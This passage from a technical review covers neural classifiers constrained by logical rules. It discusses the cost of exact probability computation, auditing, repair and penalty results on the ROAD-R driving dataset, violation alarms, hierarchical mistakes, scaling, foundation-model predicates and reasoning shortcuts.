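| Semantic probabilistic layer | Yes | Yes | Grows with the size of the compiled rules |
| CCN+, PiShield | Yes | Yes | An extra layer for every input |
| Conditioning at inference | Yes | Yes | A search for each new input |
| Minimum-cost repair | Yes | Yes | A search for each new input |

The amount of computation needed varies greatly with the rules. It is negligible in every row for three predicates, but exact methods are infeasible for some larger sets of rules.

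### Why exact probabilities are hard to compute

A set of k yes-or-no predicates has 2ᵏ combinations to check. The three driving predicates have eight, but adding two four-digit numbers from images of their digits involves a hundred million combinations of digits.

A cleverer method may avoid listing all 2ᵏ combinations of truth values, but probably not for every rule. Suppose that each of the k predicates has a probability of 0.5. Every combination is then equally likely, so the probability of a formula is the number of combinations that satisfy it divided by 2ᵏ. For Pedestrian ∨ Red, this is 3/4, or 0.75. A program that could quickly compute the exact probability of any formula could therefore also quickly count the combinations that satisfy it.

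Computer scientists call the class of such counting problems #P (pronounced "sharp P"). Computing the probability of a formula is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. Counting a formula's solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether it has any, since a count above zero means that it does. Even this simpler problem is NP-complete, and nobody has found an algorithm that solves it quickly in all cases.

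Real rules are often much easier to handle than the worst case, and knowledge compilation takes advantage of this. Before training starts, a program translates the rules into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates in which the branches of an "or" can never be true at the same time and the branches of an "and" share no variables. Engineers can then compute the exact probability that the rules hold by replacing every "and" with multiplication and every "or" with addition.

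The original formula, Pedestrian ∨ Red, lacks the first property because Pedestrian and Red can both be true. Replacing "or" with addition would give 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, which is not a probability. The longer version, Red ∨ (¬Red ∧ Pedestrian), has both properties and gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The same rewriting changed the results in fuzzy logic, but here it leaves the meaning of the rule intact.

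Compilation can be slow, but it happens only once. After that, the time for each image is proportional to the size of the circuit, and a second pass through the circuit gives the derivatives for training. For the rule "exactly one of n classes applies", Xu and colleagues report that automated reasoning of this kind reduces the work from order n² steps to order n.

The difficulty returns if the circuit becomes too large. Ahmed and colleagues trained a network to find the easiest route across maps from the game Warcraft II, divided into 12 × 12 squares. The rule that the output must be a connected path compiled into a circuit of size 10¹⁰. They could still use this circuit because they kept it separate from the circuit for the learned probabilities. MultiplexNet, an older layer, needs a list of all the alternatives that the rules allow, which for this task would have trillions of entries.

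Computing time often depends more on how closely the rules link the variables than on how many variables there are. Treewidth measures how intertwined the variables are, and it is low when the rules link them in a pattern like a family tree. Ledaguenel and colleagues note that for rules of limited treewidth, computing time grows only in proportion to the number of variables, although it grows exponentially with the treewidth.

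Methods that need only the best valid output avoid counting. Finding that output is still NP-hard in general, but the available solvers are very good. On ROAD-R, Giunchiglia and colleagues repaired each output in about a thousandth of a second at most. Conditioning at inference also avoids counting, and Ledaguenel and colleagues point out that it can be feasible for rules that make the semantic loss require too much computation.

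Newer work aims to reduce the computation that probabilistic reasoning itself requires. DeepProbLog writes out a formula covering the ways to reach an answer before it computes anything. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) replaces this step with an oracle, a procedure that checks whether the facts fixed so far already settle the answer. In the driving example, once the program assumes a red light, the answer is "stop" whether or not there is a pedestrian. The program only has to split the remaining 0.1 probability into cases with and without a pedestrian. The method saves more computation the earlier the answer is settled, so it helps little with rules that leave the answer open until the last predicate.

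The other route is approximation. Marconato and colleagues list seven systems, published between 2021 and 2026, that refine or approximate the sum in DeepProbLog. One of them, A-NeSI from 2023, trains additional neural networks to estimate the result. According to Stoian and colleagues, A-NeSI runs in polynomial time, so its running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the task, and it can still guarantee compliance with the rules. However, its probabilities are not exact, so a reported 0.92 may differ from the probability that the predicates and the rule imply.

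### What an auditor finds in the deployed classifier

A classifier trained with the semantic loss or a fuzzy penalty does not satisfy the second premise of the argument for rules, because the deployed network contains no rule to inspect. An auditor can still take the rule from the training records, run the network on many images, and count how often its outputs violate the rule. This gives a violation rate for those images but no assurance about others.

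When a rule is built in as a layer, it is part of the running program. An auditor can read PiShield's text file, remove a line and see which outputs change. A compiled circuit is harder to check. It can have ten billion elements, too many for anyone to read, so the auditor has to rely on the original formula and the program that compiled it.

Methods based on exact probabilities give the same results for logically equivalent formulas, so engineers can rewrite a confusing rule for the auditor without affecting the classifier. With fuzzy logic, the same rewrite may produce a different network the next time they train it.

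A layer that sums over combinations can also make decisions that appear to break the rules. When red light and pedestrian each have a probability of 0.4, DeepProbLog stops the car. A display limited to predicates above 0.5 would show a stopped car with no red light and no pedestrian. The auditor needs the probabilities to see that the decision follows from them.

Layers that correct a network's outputs can also hide evidence that those outputs broke a rule. If the network predicts both a red light and driving on, and the layer resolves the conflict by deleting the red light, the corrected output shows no trace of the conflict and passes every check against the rules. Developers therefore need to record the original outputs as well as the corrected ones, so that an auditor can see that the network gave the red light a score of 0.9 and can find the cases in which the layer overruled the network.

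## Whether rule-constrained classifiers make fewer implausible errors

An implausible error is a wrong output that a person can reject without seeing the input, such as a traffic light that is red and green at once. A classifier whose output layer enforces the rules cannot make such errors, so experiments have to measure what it outputs instead. If it drops "green" to satisfy the rule, the output is correct when the light is red, but wrong and plausible when the light is green.

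If the true labels always obey the rules, an output that breaks a rule contains at least one wrong label, but an output that obeys them all can still be wrong. The number of outputs that break a rule can therefore fall while the number of wrong outputs stays the same, and neither number measures how serious the remaining mistakes are.

### Rules and violations in ROAD-R

ROAD-R was the first public driving dataset to come with logical rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and removed any that the annotations contradicted or that followed from the others. For example, if only pedestrians push objects and no pedestrian is a bus, there is no need to add that buses don't push objects. They also left out norms such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because pedestrians ignore them.

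Of the 243 rules that remained, 214 forbid two labels, such as red and green, from appearing together. Another 27 connect labels to lists of alternatives, as in "if something is crossing, then it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". The last two require every box to have an agent label and every agent except a traffic light to have a location label.

The team trained six video models without the rules. The models used the same object detector but combined information from successive frames differently. More than 90% of the outputs broke at least one rule when the threshold for reporting a label was 0.1, and the figure reached 99% when the threshold was 0.9. The team's later manifesto gives 89% as the minimum. All six models sometimes reported a light that was both red and green. Eleonora Giunchiglia told Computer Vision News (2022) that she had expected 15–20% and reran the whole pipeline several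 times because she could not believe the result.

She also said that the percentage naturally rises when there are hundreds of rules. If a network broke each of 243 rules in only 1% of its outputs, independently of the others, 91% of its outputs would break at least one. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) shows a similar effect with a network that reads 97.6% of handwritten digits correctly. When the network read two one-digit numbers with a known sum, its readings added up to that sum 93% of the time. For four-digit numbers this fell to 75%, although the network read individual digits just as accurately.

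Some violations in ROAD-R are also less absurd than a light with two colours. An output with no labels breaks the two rules that require an agent and a location, and most of the models' outputs broke roughly two rules. Few labels qualify at a threshold of 0.9, so many violations there are probably omissions of this kind.

More accurate models were not necessarily more consistent. Of the six models, RCGRU scored highest at the standard setting and C2D scored lowest, but RCGRU had more violations per output.

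### Penalties and repairs

The score in these experiments is frame mean average precision (f-mAP), on a scale from 0 to 100. A predicted box matches an annotated one if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. For each label, average precision measures how well the model ranks correct detections above false ones, and f-mAP is the mean over all labels. Because f-mAP scores each label separately, a contradictory pair of labels lowers it no more than two unrelated mistakes do.

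Giunchiglia and colleagues tried adding the rules to the loss as a fuzzy penalty, repairing the outputs afterwards, and doing both. These are their scores with the Łukasiewicz penalty, which gave the best results on average at this setting:

| Model | No rules | Penalty only | Fewest-changes repair | Weighted repair | Penalty and weighted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 27.86 |
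| I3D | 30.12 | 31.03 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 31.63 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.47 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.56 |

The penalty raised the detection scores of four models by about 0.9 to 1.4 points, but none of the penalties significantly reduced the number of outputs that broke a rule.

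Repair had the opposite effect. It removed every violation, but the version that changes the fewest labels lowered all six models' scores by 0.16 to 0.40 points. The version that uses the model's reliability and confidence on each label left one score unchanged and raised the others by at most 0.18 points.

The best combined model scored 31.81, compared with 30.78 for the same model without rules. Almost all of that gain came from the penalty, which scored 31.78 alone. The repair added 0.03 points and guaranteed validity. Differences this small may be noise, especially because the table reports each method's best result across three penalty weights and nine repair thresholds, while the baseline had no such settings to tune.

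### When repair picks the wrong colour

Suppose a model gives one traffic light a score of 0.60 for red and 0.55 for green. Both scores exceed the threshold of 0.5, so the model predicts both labels. A repair that only minimises the number of changes could drop either one. The weighted repair multiplies each score by the model's average precision for that label and drops the label with the lower result. If average precision is the same for both colours, it drops green. If average precision were 10% higher for green than for red, it would drop red instead, since 0.55 × 1.1 = 0.605.

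Suppose it drops green. If the light was red, the output is now valid and correct. If the light was green, the output is valid but wrong, and the contradiction that would have exposed the error is gone.

When repair keeps the wrong colour, its output is also further from the truth than the original. "Red and green" has one wrong label whichever colour was on. "Red" has none if the light was red but two if it was green, because the model then reports an absent colour and misses the one that is present. Repair therefore reduces the expected number of wrong labels only if it picks the right colour more than half the time. Ledaguenel and colleagues proved that this type of correction never makes a right answer wrong, but their proof does not rule out making a wrong answer worse.

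Going by the model's scores, choosing red over green is only slightly better than a coin toss. If the two scores are independent probabilities, red alone has a probability of 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27 and green alone 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. If exactly one colour is on, it is therefore red in 0.27 / 0.49, or 55%, of cases. Repairing a hundred such lights would correct 55 and make 45 worse, lowering the number of wrong labels from 100 to 90. Even this small gain assumes well-calibrated probabilities, which many networks don't have. Near-ties like this one may partly explain why repair changed the scores on ROAD-R so little.

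Repair works much better where the rules leave few alternatives. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* tested this on images of handwritten digits, giving the program the correct sum along with the images. Suppose the sum is 8, and the network reads a 5 correctly with high confidence but misreads a 3 as an 8 with low confidence. If the 5 is right, the other digit can only be a 3. With one-digit numbers, such corrections raised the share of correctly read digits from 97.6% to 99.8%, eliminating about eleven errors out of twelve. In Sudoku puzzles made of handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 97.6% to 99.4%, and the share of puzzles that satisfied the rules rose from 70% to 100%.

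The same method did far less for accuracy on ROAD-R. Its underlying detector, DETR, satisfied every rule on only 27.5% of frames, and enforcing the rules raised this to 100%. The F1 score, which combines the share of reported labels that are correct with the share of true labels found, went from 0.457 to 0.461. This was a single run, and the paper does not claim an improvement in F1. The rules of addition determine one digit once the sum and the other digit are known, whereas the ROAD-R rules leave almost five million possibilities for each box. For most wrong outputs, there are many similar outputs that satisfy the rules but are also wrong.

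### Later results on driving data

Later researchers have obtained larger gains on ROAD-R by using the rules during training and enforcing them at output. In *MOD-CL*, Moriyama, Inoue and colleagues (2024) describe their entry in a competition based on the dataset. One task required every output to obey all 243 rules, so they passed their detector's outputs through the same kind of solver the original team had used. Adding a rule penalty in training raised the detector's F1 score from 0.54 to 0.61. Most of the gain came from finding more of the true labels (54% instead of 44%), while the share of reported labels that were right rose from 68% to 71%.

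All of these outputs were valid with or without the penalty, so the gain reflects fewer errors and cannot come from counting violations. Moriyama and colleagues conclude that a network should learn to satisfy the rules before a solver corrects its output. They also changed the detector so that every box has at least one agent label, which satisfies one rule in advance. They suspect this change also helped but did not measure by how much.

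They computed the penalty only for candidate boxes with at least one label above 0.5. A detector considers thousands of candidates per frame, most of which contain nothing, and the rule that every box needs an agent penalises the empty ones. Applying the penalty to every candidate could lead the network to predict road users all over the image.

Output layers also improve the score if the network trains with them. Stoian and colleagues report that PiShield raised f-mAP on ROAD-R from 28.8 to 30.3. This figure comes from the CCN+ experiments, in which Giunchiglia and colleagues tested on 19 datasets and found that their layer outperformed ordinary networks and the best earlier methods.

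Rules are most useful when labels are scarce. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained a detector on different shares of the ROAD-R labels, with and without a fuzzy penalty:

| Labels used | No penalty | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 | 24.53 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 | 26.96 |
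| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 | 31.66 |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 | 33.89 | 34.06 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 | 33.34 |

With 20% of the labels, the detector trained with the Gödel penalty scored almost as high as the baseline did with 50%. With all the labels, only the Łukasiewicz penalty raised the score, and the Gödel penalty lowered it. The baseline scored slightly higher with 75% of the labels than with all of them, which suggests that differences of a few tenths mean little.

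The penalty also lets a network learn from unlabelled frames, because checking an output against the rules requires no annotations. With 10% of the data labelled and another 10% unlabelled, the product penalty reached 27.24, compared with 24.49 for the baseline. This worked best when training started with labelled frames alone and added the penalty and the unlabelled frames later.

ROAD-Waymo is a successor to ROAD-R with 198,000 annotated frames from American cities and 251 rules. Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024) found in *ROAD-Waymo* that the Gödel penalty raised the test-set score for locations from 15.7 to 16.9 and for agents from 19.6 to 20.0, but lowered the score for actions from 16.0 to 15.7. It also made training about 2.75 times slower. They write that the penalty reduces the risk of outputs that violate safety requirements, but give no violation rates to support this. The study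 with scarce labels gives no violation rates either. The original experiments on ROAD-R measured violations, and the penalties made no significant difference to them.

### Violations as an alarm

A system can treat a contradiction as a warning instead of repairing it. A car whose classifier labels a light both red and green could slow down, consult a map or another sensor, or withhold an answer until the contradiction clears. In an example from Giunchiglia and colleagues' manifesto, one of the six models classified a light as red, then as both red and green one frame later. A system could easily have ignored the second output and kept the first reading for another moment.

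On ROAD-R, an alarm that went off whenever a prediction broke a rule would never be false, because the annotations obey every rule and any violation therefore means that some predicted label is wrong. But it would go off for about nine boxes in ten, so a classifier that abstained each time would answer for only about one in ten. Developers who want a usable alarm have to restrict it to a few rules whose violation is both rare and important, such as the rule that a traffic light cannot be both red and green.

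*TorchQL* (2023) presents a programming framework for searching a model's outputs for violations of rules, including rules that span several video frames. One rule stated that an object detected near the centre of two consecutive frames should not vanish from the third. A recent detector broke this rule 6,264 times in 15,000 frames of street video. People had annotated the relevant frame in 113 of these cases, and the detector really had missed an object in 71 of them, so about 63% of these 113 alarms were justified. In one case the detector stopped detecting a parked van just as the camera car was getting close to it.

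A second rule flagged vehicles that seemed to move impossibly fast between frames, usually because the detector had drawn a box of the wrong size. All 36 alarms that could be compared with annotations were correct.

The detector got 1,388 objects wrong in the annotated frames. The first rule's alarm caught 5.1% of these errors, and the second rule's caught 2.6%. The absence of an alarm is therefore almost no evidence that the output is right. Adding rules helps, but each rule catches only the errors that contradict it.

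There is some evidence that the errors an alarm catches are larger than average. In a *TorchQL* experiment, a model filled in missing measurements in hospital records, such as a patient's temperature, and seven rules flagged values that jumped too far from their neighbours. The flagged values made up 40% of the wrong ones but 54% of the total error. This may not carry over to classifiers, because measurements, unlike labels, can be wrong by a little or a lot.

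The same checks can be applied to human annotations. Khan and colleagues wrote the rules for ROAD-Waymo before annotation began, checked every annotation against them, and sent violations back to the annotators for review. After four rounds, no violations were left. The annotators had corrected 6,276 annotations of tracked objects, in a dataset with about 54,000 such objects. Because the check came early, Khan and colleagues could keep the rule that nothing moves both towards and away from the car at the same time. The ROAD-R team had to discard this rule.

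A system can both act on a repaired output and raise an alarm if it compares the output before and after the repair. Combining an alarm with a penalty is harder, because the penalty trains the network to avoid the rule violations that trigger the alarm. A network can satisfy the rule about traffic lights by lowering its score for green from 0.55 to 0.45, without getting any better at telling the colours apart. It would then report red when the light may be green, and no violation would trigger the alarm. The penalties on ROAD-R were too weak to have much of this effect, but a more effective penalty could make the remaining errors harder to notice.

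### Class hierarchies and serious mistakes

In many classification tasks, the classes form a tree, which provides a ready-made set of rules. Every Dalmatian is a dog and every dog is an animal, so a classifier that reports "Dalmatian" but not "dog" has made an implausible error. A coherent hierarchical classifier has an output layer that prevents such errors. PiShield includes such a layer, and Stoian and colleagues report results for it on predicting gene functions, which biologists arrange in a hierarchy. Averaged over eight datasets, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.225 to 0.241.

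Coherence does not make mistakes milder. For a photograph of a Dalmatian, "shark, fish, animal" obeys the hierarchy just as well as "poodle, dog, animal". But the hierarchy, unlike the rules of ROAD-R, can be used to measure how bad a mistake is, by counting the levels from the true class up to the first group that also contains the predicted class. This might give a distance of one level for the poodle and four for the shark.

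Luca Bertinetto and colleagues used this kind of measure in *Making Better Mistakes* (2020). They argued that image classifiers made fewer mistakes than a decade earlier, but that those mistakes were just as likely to be absurd. They proposed two training methods that use the tree. One gives the network partial credit for classes close to the right one, and the other adds up its errors at every level of the tree. Both could make mistakes less severe on average, but they generally lowered accuracy somewhat.

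Shyamgopal Karthik and colleagues replied in the 2021 paper *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes in Deep Networks*. They looked at the full distribution of mistakes and found that average severity had fallen largely because the newer classifiers made additional mild mistakes.

A classifier can lower the average severity of its mistakes just by making more mild ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that one classifier gets 80 of 100 photographs right, makes 10 mild mistakes of severity 1, and makes 10 serious ones of severity 5. The average severity of its mistakes is 3. A second classifier makes the same 10 serious mistakes and 20 mild ones, so it gets only 70 photographs right, but its average looks better at 70/30, or about 2.3. Average severity is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of mistakes at each level.

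Karthik and colleagues recommended a method from classical decision theory that does not change the trained network. For each answer, the program uses the network's probabilities to calculate the expected severity of error, then chooses the answer with the lowest value. Suppose the network gives shark 0.40, Dalmatian 0.35 and poodle 0.25, with a severity of 4 for confusing a fish with a dog and 1 for confusing two dogs. Answering "shark" has an expected severity of 0.60 × 4 = 2.4. For "Dalmatian" it is 0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.85, and for "poodle" it is 1.95. The program therefore answers "Dalmatian", although shark is the most probable class. In their experiments, this method greatly reduced the average severity of the top-ranked answers with very little loss of accuracy. Like repair, it depends on trustworthy probabilities.

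In *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification* (2023), Kanishk Jain, Karthik and Vineet Gandhi trained a second classifier to recognise only the broader groups, then used its probabilities to adjust those of the detailed one. On two standard image collections, this made mistakes less severe and increased accuracy, so the trade-off in the 2020 results is not inevitable.

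Expected severity could also guide the repair of a contradictory traffic light. Suppose the scores in the earlier example are reversed, so that green is right with a probability of 55% and red with 45%, and that driving through a red light is ten times as bad as stopping at a green one. Reporting red then has a lower expected severity (0.55 × 1 = 0.55) than reporting green (0.45 × 10 = 4.5). The weighted repair from ROAD-R would still report green if the model detected both colours equally well, because its weights include reliability and confidence but not severity.

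## Whether the gain lasts with larger and pretrained networks

The rule penalties on ROAD-R helped most when labels were scarce. This fits the common view that logical knowledge can make up for a shortage of labelled data, a finding that *Refining Neural Network Predictions Using Background Knowledge* (2023) takes as its starting point. If this were the only benefit of rules, they would become less useful as networks and datasets grow.

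When a method only corrects a finished network's outputs and the true labels obey the rules, the gain in accuracy equals the share of outputs that break a rule multiplied by the share of those that the method gets entirely right. If a network breaks a rule in 10% of its outputs and the method gets 40% of these right, accuracy rises by 4 points. A better network that breaks a rule in 1% of its outputs can gain at most 1 point.

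### Larger networks

Ledaguenel and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on three image tasks, whereas most studies compare methods on two or three networks, which reveals little about how the gain changes with size. They used small convolutional networks for handwritten digits and DenseNets, a family of image classifiers from 2017, for the other two tasks. The second task used Cifar-100, which has 100 classes in 20 broader groups, so a crocodile is also a reptile, and the networks had to predict all 120. The third used 100 classes from the photo collection ImageNet, to which the team added broader classes for a total of 271. The rules for the Cifar-100 and ImageNet tasks specify which classes contain or exclude each other.

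At each size, they compared four classifiers: one without rules, one trained with the semantic loss, one that applied the rules only at output, and one that applied the rules during training and at output. An answer counted as correct only if every label was right.

On all three tasks, the two classifiers that applied the rules at output were significantly more accurate than the two that did not. Their lead tended to shrink as the networks grew, but it levelled off above zero. Using the rules in training as well made the networks learn faster, especially in the first passes through the data. This extra benefit also shrank with size, so most of the lasting gain came from applying the rules at output. An earlier abstract, *Semantic Conditioning at Inference*, likewise reported that applying the rules only at output improves accuracy for a given amount of data or number of parameters.

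On ROAD-R, repair added almost nothing, probably because the rules leave many valid outputs. The Cifar-100 rules permit fewer, at most 121 combinations of labels. If a network gives crocodile 0.8 and reptile 0.45, then with a threshold of 0.5 it reports a crocodile that is not a reptile. The valid options are both labels (0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36), neither (0.11) and reptile alone (0.09), so the correction reports both labels, the option with the highest score.

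The digit result is less impressive because few engineers would build the classifier "without rules" for this task. The only rule is that exactly one of the ten digits applies, and Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that using it in training and at output gives the ordinary softmax classifier. DenseNets are small by current standards, so the levelling-off may not continue in the largest models.

### More data and tighter rules

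ROAD-R has only one set of rules, so it cannot be used to test the effect of stricter rules. Buleshnyi and colleagues built a generator, NeSySy, that produces random rules and matching data to specification. In their main experiments, each task has 15 yes-or-no outputs, and each rule involves three of them and forbids one of their eight combinations. A solver replaces any generated label that breaks a rule with the nearest valid one.

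They compared a plain network with three alternatives. One used a solver to repair the plain network's outputs, and another trained with a CCN+ layer. The third, a sequential model, never saw the rules. It predicted the outputs one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, and so could learn from examples which outputs occur together. With two rules per output, accuracy changed as follows relative to the plain network, in percentage points:

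| Training examples | CCN+ layer | Solver repair | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.8 | +5.3 | +8.4 |
| 400 | 0.0 | +6.1 | +9.4 |
| 4,000 | −0.6 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| 8,000 | −0.9 | +2.4 | +4.8 |
| 16,000 | −1.3 | +1.7 | +3.9 |

The gain from repair fell by more than two thirds between 400 and 16,000 examples, but it did not disappear. The sequential model, which used no rules, gained more at every size. Rules therefore help a plain network partly by compensating for the fact that it predicts each output separately, and a different architecture can do the same.

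The results for CCN+ are much weaker than those its developers reported on 19 datasets. Most of the differences in the table are within the margin of error, but the loss at 16,000 examples is about twice its standard error. Buleshnyi and colleagues suspect the cause is the layer's correction method, which adjusts the outputs one by one in a fixed order, while the solver finds the nearest valid output overall. Random rules may also suit the layer less well than the simpler rules of real datasets.

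Stricter rules did not steadily increase the benefit. With two, three and four rules per output, repair added 3.9, 2.9 and 1.6 points. The plain network broke the rules in 10.5%, 8.7% and 4.0% of its outputs, so repair produced the right answer for roughly a third to two fifths of the invalid ones. These fractions are approximate because the researchers reported the best network for each method. Very strict rules leave so few possible answers that the plain network can learn them from examples. In 3,000 generated examples, there were about 75 distinct outputs with two rules per output and about 15 with four.

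Numerical outputs behave differently because even strict rules leave infinitely many valid values. For these outputs, the improvement from solver repair nearly doubled as the number of rules per output rose from one to four. A layer that adjusts the values one at a time made predictions worse, and its preparation step timed out at three rules per output.

The generator also covers tasks with unlabelled predicates. Buleshnyi and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a network that predicted the final answer directly. DeepProbLog performed better when the rules were moderately strict, but the two were about equal when the rules were very loose or very strict. DeepProbLog's lead also faded as the researchers added layers to the networks.

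### Validity does not depend on size

The accuracy gain may vary between networks, but validity is guaranteed for all of them. Ledaguenel and colleagues' proof holds for any scores a network could produce, regardless of its size or whether it has been trained.

Good training can come close to this without a guarantee. The sequential model broke the rules in 1.1% of its outputs at two rules per output, and in none at four. But each of these tasks had only about 1,000 test examples, and finding no violations in 1,000 independent examples is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a driving system that classified 100 objects a second would produce an invalid output about every three seconds. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding solver repair to the sequential model, which would guarantee that its outputs follow the rules.

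### Prompting a pretrained model for the predicates

Foundation models now offer an alternative to learning unlabeled predicates through the rules. These models are large networks pretrained on very broad data, and users can ask them in words what an image contains. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) argues for using them as predicate networks. Without further training, the model outputs the symbols, such as the digits in an image, and an ordinary program computes the answer.

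They compared this with Scallop and ISED, two systems that train a network through the program using only the final answers. The five tasks were adding five handwritten digits (Sum5), evaluating a handwritten formula with three digits and two operators (HWF5), working out how two people in a story are related (CLUTRR), answering questions about images of simple objects (CLEVR), and naming a plant from a photo of its leaf (Leaf). These are the percentages of correct answers, with the best score for each approach and two sizes of one prompted model, Qwen2.5-VL:

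| Task | Best trained system | Qwen, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 72 billion | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5 | 97.5 | 7.5 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| HWF5 | 96.6 | 1.5 | 25.0 | 71.0 |
| CLUTRR | 40.0 | 56.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| CLEVR | 75.0 | 25.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Leaf | 82.3 | 21.5 | 39.0 | 50.9 |

Prompting won on two tasks and lost on three, but the larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one on all five. On the three tasks where prompting lost, the best prompted models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are several generations old, so the improvement with model size matters more than the remaining gaps.

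Some of the accuracy gaps are also larger than the differences in perception behind them. A sum of five digits is usually wrong if any digit is misread. If errors are independent and rarely cancel out, 86.0% accuracy on Sum5 corresponds to reading about 97% of single digits correctly, and 97.5% corresponds to about 99.5%.

The comparison favours prompting in one respect, because the prompts included a few worked examples, such as five digits with their values, while the trained systems never saw a labelled symbol. This is very little predicate supervision, but it gives the model the meaning of each name directly.

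Stein and colleagues also added slight noise to the test images. The trained system lost 21 points on HWF5 and 11 on Leaf, while the prompted one lost 6 on both. They conclude that the trained networks had fitted peculiarities of their datasets.

### The program pitfall

The trained systems led on Leaf because their networks "hallucinate" symbols that make the program give the right answer, a problem Stein and colleagues call the program pitfall. The program for this task is a decision tree, based on a plant database, that identifies the species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture. As in the driving example, training rewards whatever properties lead to the right answer, even if the photo does not show them.

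In the cases that Scallop got right and prompted Gemini got wrong, Scallop had used the correct symbols 14% of the time on CLEVR, 16% on Leaf and never on CLUTRR. In one CLUTRR story, Gemini extracted the right family relationships, but the program could not derive the answer from them. Scallop wrongly identified Benjamin as Timothy's son, which led the program to the correct answer.

The Leaf figure comes from ten people, recruited online, who judged 15 of Scallop's answers for each property. They rejected 59% of its answers about edges, 60% of those about shapes and 47% of those about texture, though they agreed so little on texture that the last figure is nearly meaningless. These rates don't apply to Scallop's answers in general, because the researchers selected cases in which the other system had failed.

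Some of the "hallucinated" properties may be true of the plant. In one photo a folded leaf looked oblong, but Scallop reported "elliptical", which is correct for the species. A network could do this by recognising the species from other cues and then reporting the properties that the tree requires. An auditor would then read that the leaf's shape led to the species, when the network had derived the shape from the species.

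The pitfall includes reasoning shortcuts, where several sets of symbols give the right answer and the network learns a wrong one. It also includes cases where the program is faulty and only wrong symbols give the right answer. Suppose the driving data include a scene labelled "stop" in which an ambulance is crossing and there is no pedestrian or red light. Under the driving rule, training pushes the network towards detecting a pedestrian or a red light that isn't there. A prompted model not trained on these labels could correctly report that neither is present. The program would then answer "go", which is dangerous, but a tester would see right away that the rule was missing a case.

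### How well pretrained models detect predicates

Prompting avoids the program pitfall only if the pretrained model detects the predicates well. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared three such models with human annotations. They measured precision, the share of reported predicates that are present, and recall, the share of present predicates that the model reports. On photos of birds, with 112 predicates such as the shape of the bill, Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On celebrities' faces, the best model, LLaVA, reached only 0.69 and 0.67. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, CLIP had the highest precision, 0.32, and a recall of 0.30.

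The last result is surprising, because colours and shapes are among the simplest predicates. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures were too unlike the models' training data. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a predicate is easy for a model because it is easy for a person. The three models were small even by 2025 standards, and larger ones may do better. However, in *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) could still make predicates more accurate by adding expert labels for as little as 1% of the data.

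A classifier can be accurate even when its predicates are bad. In the 2025 study, one classifier built on CLIP's judgements scored 0.96 out of 1 at telling whether a picture contained a red pill-shaped object, although its predicates scored only 0.31 against the human annotations. It had learned from data how to combine the predicates, so it could use whatever information they carried. With a fixed rule such as "red and pill-shaped", however, the classifier gives wrong answers if the detector cannot recognise red, and ordinary accuracy tests reveal the problem.

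### Rules on top of a strong detector

The case against rules is that a pretrained model that supplies good predicates could also answer the whole question itself. Human-written programs then become the bottleneck, as in the story about Benjamin and Timothy. Stein and colleagues favour programs but accept this point, and they consider choosing the symbols and program the main unsolved problem.

One argument for rules is that a program carries out its steps exactly, however many there are. Stein and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on CLUTRR and CLEVR, both with a program and with a prompt to reason step by step in words. As the questions became more complex, accuracy stayed high with the program, while the model on its own fell behind. Models that reason better could narrow this gap too, but they would not guarantee that the answer follows from the reported predicates. That guarantee also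 lets a tester trace a wrong answer to its source. In one CLEVR question, the answer was wrong because Gemini had mistaken a green cylinder for rubber.

Ledaguenel and colleagues add that correction at output suits pretrained networks, because many tasks with different rules can share one model. Smaller networks are still useful, since, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, some specialised fields lack pretraining data and some devices, perhaps including a car's onboard computer, cannot run a large model. The accuracy gain from rules is largest with a small network and few labels.

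## Predicates that satisfy the rules with the wrong meaning

A classifier can satisfy its rules and label every image correctly while its predicates detect the wrong things. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. It can happen even if the rules are true and complete and the training labels contain no errors.

Researchers have observed reasoning shortcuts since at least 2018. But according to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023), they generally believed that the rules would produce good predicates and that any bad ones were artifacts of training.

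### Remapping the predicates

Leaving the green light aside, the driving example has four kinds of scene. The table compares a network whose predicates are correct with two that have learned a shortcut:

| Scene | Decision | Correct predicates | Names swapped | One predicate for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | None | None | None |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light |
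| Red light only | Stop | Red light | Pedestrian | Red light |
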